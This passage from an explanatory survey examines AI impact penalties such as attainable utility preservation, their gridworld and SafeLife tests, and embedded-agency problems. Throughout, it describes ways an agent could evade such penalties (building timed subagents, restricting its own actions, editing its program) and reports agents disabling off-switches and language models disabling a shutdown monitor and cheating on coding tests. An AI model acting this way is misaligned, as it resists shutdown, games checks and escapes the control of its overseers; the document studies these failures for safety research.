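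Turner proposed setting λ in the usual way, by starting with a high value and lowering it slowly. This avoids catastrophe if every catastrophic plan has, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful plan the designer would accept. In Lindner and colleagues' example of a dangerously narrow range, the destructive plan had only 2.1 times the impact of the careful one.

### One test with an off-switch

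Turner tested the final formula only in the small grid with the off-switch. With the earlier formula and a one-step comparison, the agent disables the switch and reaches its goal whenever λ is at most 1. With the final formula, it does so only when λ is at most 0.125. Turner noted that the final formula no longer penalizes finishing the level, so the whole penalty comes from following the best plan for R on the way to the goal.

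This looks like a large improvement, but some algebra by Rohin Shah, who had doubted AUP's usefulness in 2018, suggests another explanation. Take a predictable world and a step of the best plan that earns nothing at once. Then V\*_R(*s*) = γV\*_R(*s′*) and Q_R(*s*, ∅) = γV\*_R(*s″*), so the fraction in the penalty becomes

( V\*_R(*s′*) − V\*_R(*s″*) ) / ( γV\*_R(*s′*) − γV\*_R(*s″*) ) = 1/γ

The size of the improvement cancels out, so the penalty for each such step is λ/γ, whether the agent is disabling its off-switch or crossing an empty room. With almost no discounting, a route with eight such steps and a reward of 1 at the end stops being worthwhile at λ = 0.125, even if there is no off-switch. The lower threshold is therefore not evidence that the formula specifically penalizes resistance to shutdown.

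The factory example looks better because bending wire is not the best plan there. The formula in effect measures how closely an action follows the best available plan. Ordinary work gets a small penalty when the best plan is a takeover, but the full penalty when the best plan is the work itself. Turner left open whether the formula would favour mild behaviour in richer environments.

### Evasion by timing

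The commenter ofer, and then Armstrong, found a way for an agent to build a subagent under the final formula. The formula still uses a stepwise baseline, so it could penalize only the act of building the subagent.

Suppose building the subagent takes ten turns and is close to the best plan for R. The agent instructs the subagent to restrain the agent for one turn before maximising R if the subagent is ready on time, but to start maximising R at once if it is ready a turn late. Either way, the subagent starts maximising R on turn 12. Continuing to build therefore leaves the agent with the same prospects as pausing for a turn. The penalty for each step of construction is zero, and the agent loses only one turn by evading it.

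Turner's inequality still holds here, but it gives no protection. V\*_R was high from the start, because the agent was always able to build the subagent, so the agent can collect that value without raising it. When a commenter asked how an agent under a heavy penalty could acquire the power to build a subagent, Armstrong similarly replied that the agent begins with enormous potential power, and that the penalty is supposed to stop it from turning this into actual power.

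### Restricting one's own future actions

Armstrong considered the subagent one clear example of a more general fault. AUP defines power by what the agent could do if it tried, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what AUP counts it as able to do. He compared this to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could listen to the sirens without steering towards them.

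*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example without a second robot. In the grid with the blue and red buttons, the agent first disables its own ability to turn while walking. It can then take the short corridor to the blue button. Its attainable utility for the red button never rises, because it can no longer turn south to that button on the way.

A penalty on losses would apply to this trick, because an agent that cannot turn can no longer reach the red button, and its attainable utility falls from 0.43 to 0. But a lock with a timer could avoid that penalty. If the agent is one move from the red button and the lock opens after seven turns, the agent could press the button on the eighth turn. Its attainable utility is then 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, the same as at the start. The agent would have to keep adjusting the timer to its distance from the button, which is easier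 than building a robot that does the same.

The evasion by timing works similarly, since the agent has the subagent hold it back for a turn. Turner's final formula is especially vulnerable to such evasions because it no longer penalises an agent for giving up abilities.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's general statement and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. He was not discouraged at first, because critics had repeatedly said that a problem doomed AUP, only for it to turn out to be a design choice he could change. He granted that this problem had survived all his other improvements, but took that as only weak evidence that it was insurmountable. After a commenter suggested that the loophole comes from modelling the agent as separate from its environment, he thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists. Armstrong expected AUP to fail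 for superintelligent agents, but admitted that this was partly a feeling, based on years of building and breaking impact measures, that he could not formalize.

### Is attainable reward a good proxy for power?

Shah objected to the repair even if agents could not evade the penalty. An optimal agent in a fully predictable world knows from the beginning how much reward it will get, so nothing it does changes its expectations about R. Its prospects for other goals do change, because it is not pursuing them optimally, and they usually improve when it gains power. Shah therefore thought auxiliary rewards were a good proxy for power, although a sufficiently clever agent could game them, and that Turner had discarded the main benefit of AUP by removing them.

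Shah also worked out what remains if the penalty has a constant scale instead of Turner's denominator. In a predictable world where idling changes nothing, and for plans whose steps are never worse than idling, the agent in effect maximises

R(*s*) − *k* · V\*_R(*s*)

for some constant *k* that grows with λ. It gets a penalty for reaching good states in proportion to how good they are. Shah thought this resembled telling an agent to settle for a mediocre result more than it resembled measuring impact.

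Another commenter pointed out that the formula discourages harmless long-term planning. Suppose an agent can earn 1 on every step by repeating one action, or spend three steps preparing and earn 10 on the fourth. Even if the preparation is very specific to the task and involves no generally useful resources, it improves the agent's prospects for R, so the agent might keep repeating the first action.

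Turner defended the idea behind the formula, rather than the formula itself, with the example of a factory manager. An owner can tell the manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines, and the manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that the instruction makes sense only because the owner has named what is forbidden. Even then, it is unclear whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. Shah added that it is harder still to say what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but did not settle them.

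Krakovna objected that the repaired penalty could not prevent ordinary side effects even in principle. Random auxiliary rewards cover many outcomes that people might care about, whereas the agent's own reward usually leaves most of them out. If the agent's reward captured everything people wanted, nobody would need an impact measure. Her example was an AI designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks makes it better at the task, so it is penalized for reading them. If it carelessly lets a virus escape and causes a pandemic, it gets no penalty, because the pandemic does not help it design viruses.

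She also suspected that, depending on λ, such an agent would either do nothing or maximise its reward. To test this, she suggested an environment in which the agent could do nothing, put a strawberry on a plate, or put the strawberry on the plate while taking over the world. With a good penalty, some value of λ should make the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, so that its behaviour does not jump from inaction to takeover as λ changes.

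Turner replied that he had designed the repair for superintelligent agents, for which he considered power-seeking the main danger. He argued that an agent intelligent enough to know that breaking vases would get it into trouble will avoid breaking them as long as people keep power over it. He agreed that the repaired penalty was wildly inappropriate for less capable agents and that his equations did not work as well as he had hoped, but he pointed out that a superintelligent agent could also evade a penalty based on random auxiliary rewards. Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main danger, because accidental nuclear war and pandemics could devastate the world without anyone taking it over, and an AI could trigger them just as easily.

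Her virus example is the strongest of these objections because it requires neither a clever evasion nor an unusual environment. Turner's reply answers it only if people can still correct the AI after the harm, and a pandemic may make that impossible.

When Turner finished the series of essays that contains the repair, he listed how confident he was in its main claims:

| Claim | Turner's credence in 2020 |
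|---|---|
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists, as far as specifying the agent's objective goes | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's ability at its own goal works better than using other goals | 65% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for less-than-human agents on a very wide range of real tasks | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
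| If it is true, an agent that really did not gain power would not cause a catastrophe | 85% |

Multiplying the last two figures gives about 60% confidence in the idea of avoiding catastrophe by not gaining power, more than twice his confidence that anyone could write that idea as a simple formula. He later added a note to the essay containing the repair, saying that the essay wrongly treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, a view he rejected in 2022.

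### Penalties on changes in belief

Turner and Krakovna disagreed in part about what an impact penalty is supposed to achieve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which Turner co-wrote, says that researchers had not agreed on what formal problem these penalties solve. It treats the problem as a game between the AI and its designer in which the true reward function is unknown, and defines a negative side effect as something that reduces the value the AI could still achieve for the true reward. By this standard, an agent that keeps its auxiliary values constant while a subagent ruins everything else has failed, even if its penalty is zero. But the agent cannot calculate the standard directly, so it still needs a substitute that it might game.

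Nayebi's 2025 design for corrigible agents uses a penalty on the agent's beliefs. Let *b* be the agent's probabilities for the possible states of the world before it acts, and *b′* the probabilities it predicts for the next state. With *k* auxiliary functions *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, each of which gives a state a score between 0 and 1, the penalty is

(1/*k*) · Σᵢ | E[*u*ᵢ(*S*)] under *b* − E[*u*ᵢ(*S*)] under *b′* |

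One function might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it does not. An action that lowers the chance of a working switch from 99% to 60% changes the function's expected value by 0.39.

This penalty averages scores over states and does not include attainable utility, which is how well the agent could do if it tried. Nayebi calls it an extension of AUP, but it is closer to the "twenty billion questions" proposal. An agent therefore gains nothing by restricting its own future actions, unless one of the functions describes what the agent itself can do.

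The penalty also rises if a subagent changes one of the scores while the agent idles, because the comparison uses an imaginary null action that freezes the world and leaves *b* unchanged. But the penalty rises too when the person at the end of the conveyor belt eats the sushi, so this design gives the agent a reason to interfere, as the starting-state baseline did. That reason is strong because no amount of task reward can outweigh the penalty.

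Because the penalty compares average scores, it can also miss risky actions. Suppose a reservoir is half full, with a score of 0.5, and an action will either empty it or fill it with equal probability. The expected score is still 0.5, so the penalty is zero. The designer could add functions that measure how far the water is from its usual level, but would have to think of them first. The penalty also depends on the agent's own beliefs, so it will miss changes that a stuck camera hides from the agent.

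Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many steps also covers very few agents. It requires three safety margins, each larger than

2*B*_max · γ / (1 − γ)

*B*_max is the sum of the weights on the four safety goals plus the largest weighted task reward. One of the margins is at most the weight on low impact. The other three safety goals have larger weights, so *B*_max is more than four times the weight on low impact. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at most at about 1% of an immediate one. It would have no use for a subagent that takes ten turns to build, and the theorem does not cover agents patient enough to benefit from one.

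### Making evasion free

Hudson's approach to corrigibility removes the benefit of evading correction instead of penalising evasion. Suppose an agent can reach its target in three steps, but on the way it crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour past a button that disables these requests takes five steps. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the direct route is worth 0.81 if the agent refuses any shutdown request and about 0.41 if it accepts. The detour is worth 0.66. If the designer bans refusals, the agent will therefore take the detour and press the button.

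Hudson instead lets the agent refuse shutdown requests without penalty, and scores each plan as if the agent would refuse, plus a small bonus if it accepts. With a bonus of 0.01, the direct route scores 0.82 if the agent accepts and 0.81 if it refuses, while the detour scores at most 0.67, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that tampers with the scoring comes too late to affect its own reward.

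To test the idea, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time. They still tried to cheat in 92% of cases, so the change affected their resistance to shutdown but not the misbehaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

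The method works only if the designer can reduce evasion to a single choice, whether to accept or refuse a request that arrives through a known channel. An impact penalty has no such channel, because an agent can lower the penalty through its sensors, a subagent or a restriction on itself, and nobody has a complete list of the ways. Hudson also notes that an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and suggests that work on conservative behaviour, including AUP, could reduce that risk.

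## Which assumptions fail when the agent is part of the world it measures?

The penalty formulas describe a dualistic agent, which is outside its world the way a player is outside a video game. A real agent is part of the world even when it does nothing, so several assumptions behind the formulas fail or hold only roughly.

### Seven assumptions and four problems

Demski and Garrabrant divide the study of embedded agents into four problems in *Embedded Agency*, though they regard them as parts of a single one:

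- Decision theory concerns how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is just another fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models are models that are good enough to plan with and small enough to fit inside the agent.
- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can build, or turn into, a more intelligent successor that keeps its goals.
- Subsystem alignment concerns how to stop the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

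Seven assumptions of the penalty formulas touch on these problems.

| Assumption | Where it enters the penalty | Problem it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed boundary separates agent and world | The state *s*, and the division of a history into actions and observations | Decision theory |
| The set of actions never changes | The maximum over actions in every Q-value | Robust delegation |
| The null action has no physical effect | Q(*s*, ∅) and the inaction baselines | Decision theory |
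| Another policy can replace the agent's own while the world stays the same | Attainable utility and reachability | Decision theory |
| Computation is free | The calculation of every term | Embedded world-models |
| Time comes in steps | The sum of penalties, and the length of one null action | Embedded world-models |
| The agent's model can contain the world, including the agent | Every expected value | Embedded world-models |

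Decision theory matters most here because an agent with an impact penalty has to evaluate the null action, which it rarely takes while working. The value of the null action enters the penalty for every other action, so one error in that value can distort every penalty. An ordinary planner that misjudges an option it never takes loses only the reward that option would have brought.

None of the formulas include subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that sets up a part of itself to make money. That part might propose plans that seem only to earn money but would destroy the world. It might also understate a plan's impact. This problem isn't specific to impact measures, because a faulty part could mislead an agent with any goal.

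### Where the agent ends

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring describe agents that the environment itself computes. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their eight neighbours. The agent is a square of cells that scores 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Patterns moving in from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to change or move. They point out that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear.

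Suppose the agent starts as a 10-by-10 square of cells and grows to 20 by 20. If the designer counts only the original 100 cells as the agent, the agent has changed 300 cells of the world. If the boundary moves with the agent, those 300 cells are now part of the agent and its growth has no impact. The physics of the grid does not determine which description is right.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a condition under which a boundary does exist. Their agent is also a pattern inside a larger computation. Let Θ be the cells that store its internal state, X its input cells, and bᵏ(Θ) the outside cells that determine what happens in Θ over *k* steps. The condition is that for some *k*

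bᵏ(Θ) = X

Everything that can change the agent's internal state must come in through its inputs. When this condition holds, the rest of the world is an ordinary environment with hidden states, and the agent is an ordinary policy. A robot whose memory a technician could rewrite doesn't meet it, nor does a partially embedded agent that can reach its own memory with its arm.

The boundary also determines what counts as an action. Suppose a delivery robot can move left, move right or wait, and one of its auxiliary goals is to stack a shelf, which it cannot do. The robot then attaches a lifting arm and writes itself a fourth command, "lift", with which it could stack the shelf and score 0.8. If the formula still takes the maximum over the three old commands, the attainable score stays at 0 and the penalty does not include the gain. The designer could prevent this by treating the electrical signals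 to the motors as the actions, because those signals would also control the arm, but this would fail if the robot built a new controller.

### The null action

The stepwise baseline gives the null action a penalty of zero by definition. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. A robot that stands idle in front of a fire exit still blocks the exit and draws power. The influence is probably small for a vacuum cleaner and larger for an AI whose operators are watching it and waiting for its advice.

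It is harder to say what would follow from inaction when the agent knows that it will act. The standard way to calculate an expected value given the null action is

E[value | ∅] = Σ value · P(value and ∅) / P(∅)

If the agent is certain that it won't idle, P(∅) is 0 and the division has no answer.

Reasoning by logical proof instead of probability does not avoid the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10, knows its own source code, and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0. It then takes the $5, which makes both statements true. The second is true because in logic an "if" statement with a false premise is always true. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", one can prove P, so this agent will find the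 proof if it searches long enough.

An impact penalty could go wrong in the same way. A robot that has proved it will knock over a vase can also prove "if I do nothing, the vase will break". If the penalty uses that statement as its baseline, knocking over the vase counts as no change and incurs no penalty.

An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own actions can condition on an unlikely one without dividing by zero, but the answer may still not make sense. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it associates turning right with being insane. Similarly, suppose a robot idles on one step in 10,000, nearly always because its battery has failed, and a technician then comes and moves the furniture. The robot's model will predict moved furniture whenever it idles. If the impact measure compares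 ordinary work with idling, it will then penalize the robot for the furniture staying where it was.

Another remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally, so that it learns what really happens. This suits the stepwise baseline, since a robot can often pause safely for a moment, but it doesn't help with the inaction baseline, because the agent would have to do nothing for the whole task to sample a world where it has never acted.

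### Swapping in another policy

A dualistic agent can calculate attainable utility by imagining a different policy in an unchanged world. But an embedded agent's policy is a program stored in the world, where other things can read it, so changing the policy also changes the world.

Orseau and Ring show that once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is some environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In such an environment, the reward depends on which program the agent runs, regardless of its actions.

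In a less extreme case, a gate opens only for robots running certified gardening software, and one of a gardening robot's auxiliary goals is to be in the vault behind it. The attainable score for that goal is 1 if the formula swaps in a vault-seeking policy but keeps the gate's response to the old program, and 0 if the gate inspects the new program. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not specify which calculation is right, because the two never differ in a dualistic world.

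### What is left of the agent's choice

Orseau and Ring's final model removes the agent's actions from the mathematics altogether. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ the part of the world that the designer regards as the agent at time *t*. The value of a history up to that time is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · *u*(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment's own workings produce πₜ, *u* is a score, and γₜ is its weight. The sum is over every possible πₜ. Unlike a Q-value, which contains a maximum over the agent's next actions, this formula has no actions and no maximum. The only maximization happens earlier, in the search for the highest-value initial program up to a certain length.

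Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program exercises "genuine choice". Even that depends on viewpoint, since the programmers are also part of the environment.

This leaves room for one kind of impact measure, in which a designer compares the future that follows from the real program with the future that follows from a blank one of the same length. It would resemble the inaction baseline, with the designer's decision in place of the agent's. The stepwise baseline has no such counterpart, because the model contains no moment at which the agent could have skipped an action. Making the agent skip one would require editing its bits from outside the world, which the model doesn't allow.

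### Turner's list of flaws

Turner named embedded agency as a flaw when he proposed AUP in 2018. He noted that AUP "leans heavily on counterfactuals" and listed four other concerns.

Turner did not know how an agent might reason about someone switching it off and on again. The 2018 formula gives every goal a score of 0 after shutdown and cannot represent a restart. He also proved that an agent does nothing if it is certain that someone will shut it down before the end of the current epoch, whatever it does. So an office robot that expects the staff to switch it off every evening would treat the first evening's shutdown as permanent and do no work that morning.

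A second concern was self-improvement. Turner expected AUP to penalise it heavily, because a general improvement makes the agent better at almost every goal, but the formalism could not express this properly. He also mentioned an unusual exception, where an improvement might work only while the agent pursues its own penalised goal, leaving its attainable utility for every other goal unchanged. He thought intent verification would prevent this, but that rule has its own problems.

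Turner also asked what happens if time does not come in steps. Suppose a robot opens a door, raising its attainable utility for some goal from 0.5 to 0.7, and then closes it, returning the value to 0.5. The penalty is 0 if this is scored as one action, but 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 if it is scored as two. Turner showed that dividing actions more finely can raise the total penalty but never lower it, while the reference action that sets the unit of impact remains a single action. Finer steps therefore make the agent more cautious, perhaps to the point of uselessness. Scoring a whole plan at once would make the penalty depend less on step length, but the agent might then judge the same plan differently halfway through. This is one of the milder failures, since a digital agent has a clock and the designer can choose the length of a step.

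Turner's last concern was that computation uses energy, so he suspected that trying as hard as possible to minimise impact has an impact itself. He was responding to the worry that an AI told to paint one car pink with little impact might search through bizarre plans to reduce its impact in the twentieth decimal place.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the first plan an agent finds has an impact of 8 units, each hour of computing halves that figure, and the electricity for each hour has an impact of 1 unit. After *n* hours the total is

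8/2ⁿ + *n*

This is 5 after one hour, 4 after two or three, and 4.5 after four, so the agent should stop after two or three hours. A formula that ignores computation leaves out the *n*, so the agent keeps searching.

Turner imagined that an embedded AUP agent might replace its decision rule, which picks the first step of the best possible plan, with a milder one. He expected this to be an improvement if the agent could do it properly, but said he didn't know how to reason about the case. The agent would also need to work out when to stop, which takes more computation. Orseau and Ring also note that an embedded agent affects its environment by calculating the consequences of its actions. They avoid this circularity by scoring whole programs from outside, which doesn't help an agent that has to calculate its own penalty.

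### Internal changes

In 2020 a reader suggested to Turner that AUP's self-restriction loophole, in which an agent limits its own future actions, results from the dualistic model. The reader argued that restricting itself this way should greatly improve the agent's prospects for its main goal, but that the penalty would miss this because the change is internal. The reader then asked what stops a powerful agent from reprogramming itself to avoid the penalty if the model ignores internal changes.

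Turner found the diagnosis plausible. He answered that if the model does not represent the internal change, the optimal policy cannot predict any benefit from it and so will not make it. He did not know what would happen if the model does represent the change, because he was unsure how the agent would model itself.

In the grid with the red button, the penalty depends on whether the designer counts the robot's program as part of the agent or part of the world. Suppose the robot stands one move from the button and has edited its program so that it can never turn south to press it. If the program is part of the agent, the formula ignores the edit and substitutes the best policy for pressing the button. Attainable utility is then 0.9, compared with 0.43 at the start, so the penalty on gains is 0.47. If the program is part of the world, the edit counts as a physical restriction, like a locked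 leg, and both attainable utility and the penalty on gains are 0.

The reader's diagnosis is only partly right, because a robot that locks its legs evades the penalty even in a dualistic model. Turner's first case offers some protection only while the agent's model leaves out the agent's own program. A capable agent that learns about computers would probably add its program to the model.

### A model smaller than the world

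An embedded agent is too small to store a complete model of its world, so the true world is not among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant note that many theoretical guarantees of good learning then no longer hold.

Prediction errors may do limited damage to an impact penalty, because errors shared by the predictions with and without the agent's action cancel. Suppose a model predicts a factory's daily steel use with an error of about 5 tonnes. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the difference between the predictions is off by about 7 tonnes, which is too large an error to detect a real change of 2 tonnes. If the model overestimates both figures by the same 5 tonnes, the difference is correct. Errors about the agent itself are less likely to cancel, because it acts in only one of the two futures.

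Theorists have made progress with models that include the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that uses a single predictor for its own actions and its observations. This agent's behaviour is too complex to be among its own hypotheses. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor fails to learn even an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. They don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence. A modified predictor does learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that Orseau and Ring's model makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

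In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct idealised agents that include themselves among their hypotheses. Such an agent predicts its own actions and treats each one as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

### Do recent models define inaction?

Neither of these models singles out an action that counts as doing nothing. Meulemans and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", which gives every possible history a nonzero probability. An agent meets this requirement if it considers the hypothesis that everything is random. A null action would then have a definite value, but that value might come mostly from a far-fetched hypothesis, just as the cosmic ray determined what the other agent expected from turning right.

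Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent can hold a "dogmatic" belief that departing from its usual policy is a sign that it is in a low-reward world. The agent therefore never departs from that policy and never discovers the mistake. A busy agent could hold such a belief about idleness, and its impact baseline would then be wrong for as long as it kept working.

Treating actions as evidence would also change an agent's estimate of its impact. Suppose 1,000 identical delivery robots are each about to cross a lawn, and each crossing flattens one square metre of grass. If a robot considers an intervention that changes only its own action, idling saves one square metre. If it treats its action as evidence, idling suggests that the other 999 robots will idle too, which would save about 1,000 square metres in total. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential calculation. They consider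 the intervention artificial for an embedded agent, because nothing outside the universe makes the agent's choice. The larger figure reflects the shared program's total effect on the lawn, but a designer using it would have to set a lower penalty weight for robots with many copies, or none of them would cross.

Two other models do not provide a definition either. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes actions and observations as one process with no outside input, so there is nowhere to insert an action the agent did not take. Lewandowski and colleagues compare their agent with a baseline, but the baseline is an agent that has stopped learning and still acts.

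Work that does use inaction as a baseline stipulates what counts as inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) calculates the effect of an action as Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, ∅), as AUP does, and takes the null action ∅ as given. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which puts a price on the side effects of software agents, uses a contract that specifies the null action for each situation in advance, so the operator cannot choose a flattering default afterwards. The contract also lists which external systems count, such as databases and financial ledgers, and there is no charge for internal reasoning. This is a reasonable solution if all of the agent's actions pass through a fixed software interface, but it would not hold for an agent that can change the interface.

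Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a different baseline, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes. The agent may hand control to a human at every step, and the baseline is how well an agent that always did so would perform. It therefore depends on what a person would do, not on what doing nothing means. A human driver would also keep a car on the road where an idle agent would crash. But the proposal measures performance, and someone would have to adapt it to measure impact.

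### A switch as the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein had already avoided several of these assumptions. Their baseline depends only on whether the start signal gets through its wire (X) or not (¬X), a physical event that one could in principle describe without knowing what an agent is. The comparison needs no null action, alternative policy for the agent, or boundary between the agent and the world.

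Some of the old difficulties remain in another form. A running AI knows that X happened, so it has to calculate with the probabilities from before the signal arrived, or it will again divide by zero. The reason the signal failed also matters. If people expect the gas around the wire to block one signal in a billion and then see no response, they will suspect that their estimate was wrong and probably try again, so the world of ¬X may soon contain the AI as well. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge both problems and suggest that methods from other work could deal with them. The list of variables also still requires a rough boundary between the AI and the world, because it must leave out the AI's own electricity use.

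The biggest problem with this baseline is chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow quickly. If a difference of one millimetre doubled every day, it would exceed 1,000 kilometres after 30 days. The worlds with and without the AI would soon differ everywhere, even if the AI did almost nothing. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) argues that chaos can make counterfactual predictions unreliable even for someone who knows the form of the equations, because measurements are never exact.

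Armstrong and Levinstein answer that only predictable differences should count. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter. Getting apricots instead of biscuits changes the person's vote, which decides a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have foreseen it, so they do not regard the breakfast as high impact. In their formula, if the AI's estimate of the chance of rain in Dhaka on a certain day is 10% whether or not the AI is turned on, the penalty for that variable is 0, even though the actual weather will differ.

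This answer becomes weaker as the AI improves. An AI with a near-perfect model of the atmosphere might predict rain if it is on and sunshine if it is off, and the penalty for the same variable would rise from 0 to 1. Lindner and colleagues conclude that highly capable agents in such environments have a strong incentive to do nothing, and that the stepwise baseline has the same fault. Using broader variables does not solve the problem, because the weather in a whole region is chaotic too. If the designer lowers the penalty weight until the agent can move around, the penalty may no longer stop the agent from causing a hurricane. Limiting the agent's ability to predict would reduce the incentive to do nothing, but Lindner and colleagues reject this because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

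Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals copes better with chaos. It measures impact by how much data about the future an unlimited reasoner would need before the evidence was ten times more likely in one case than in the other, with the AI having been on or off. Ordinary weather would reveal little, even if the AI had changed it, while an AI that rebuilt the planet would leave signs in almost any sample. But no AI can run an unlimited reasoner, so it would have to estimate the answer with its own limited one. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI might modify this estimator. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should not want to corrupt the estimate, because a careless definition could identify the estimator with a particular box that the AI can physically alter.

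## How have impact penalties fared in tests, and did the tests allow evasion?

Armstrong, Turner and Krakovna argued about evasion mostly with worked examples. Experiments with trained agents have tested whether a penalty prevents side effects when the agent has no obvious way to evade it, which is an easier question.

### Small grids, 2017 to 2020

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced what became a standard test for side effects. An agent on a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box blocks its way. The quickest option is to push the box down, which leaves it stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer, but the agent can still push it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it is against a wall. Two deep reinforcement learning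 agents without an impact penalty learned to earn a high reward and ignored whether they could move the box back.

Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties on this grid and on their own sushi and vase grids. For each combination of baseline and deviation measure, they trained a simple learner for 10,000 episodes and averaged the hidden score over 20 runs. The table lists the tests each combination failed when the measures discounted later steps.

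| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline | Box | Vase, box | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, counting gains and losses | Sushi | Vase | None |

The simplest measure failed the box test because the agent cannot return exactly to the baseline even after the careful push. It can move the box back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box. Both pushes got the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter path. Relative reachability without discounting also passed all three tests under the inaction baseline. In a fourth grid, the agent could disable its off-switch. Under the inaction baseline, it did so when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains.

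An agent with no penalty already scored 0.98 in the vase grid and 0.8 in the sushi grid, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, so those two grids mainly show which penalties create new problems. Of the three tests in the table, only the box test shows a penalty preventing a side effect that the agent would otherwise cause. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight penalty weights for each combination and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who does not know which side effects to expect has no such score with which to choose a weight.

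Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five similar grids, using 30 random auxiliary rewards. In each grid, an agent scored 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing a particular side effect. An ordinary learner pushed a box into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The full version of AUP, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, behaved as intended in all five grids.

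Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. The agent blocked a pallet headed to a person when its baseline was the starting state, and it rescued a vase and then returned it to the belt when its baseline was inaction. It disabled its off-switch when the penalty counted only losses or had no rollouts. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues had paired it with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only. They expected it to pass all five with AUP's design choices. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for those choices than for measuring attainable utility instead of reachability.

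None of these agents could have carried out the evasions Armstrong described. They could only move in four directions or do nothing. The grids contained nothing that could blind them and no parts for building a second robot, and the agents' programs lay outside the grids. Their success is therefore not evidence that a penalty would withstand observational wireheading, subagents or self-restriction.

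Offsetting is a partial exception. A very simple learner discovered by trial and error that putting the vase back lowered its penalty, so an agent doesn't need much intelligence to find a loophole. But the learner lowered the penalty by returning the world to the baseline, and the measurement stayed accurate.

### SafeLife

Each early grid had dozens of states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Orseau and Ring also used. An agent walks around the grid and adds or removes living cells, earning points for making patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. Nearby green patterns earn it nothing and collapse easily if disturbed. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

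Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing where each type of cell tends to be after the agent's run with where it tends to be after a run without the agent. They average over 1,000 states in each case because a single state would mostly reflect chance. The score, which the agent never observes, is the amount of movement, creation and removal of cells needed to turn one average into the other.

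They also trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting state. The table gives results for the task of removing red cells, as fractions of the maximum possible.

| Spawners in the level? | Weight λ | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| No | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
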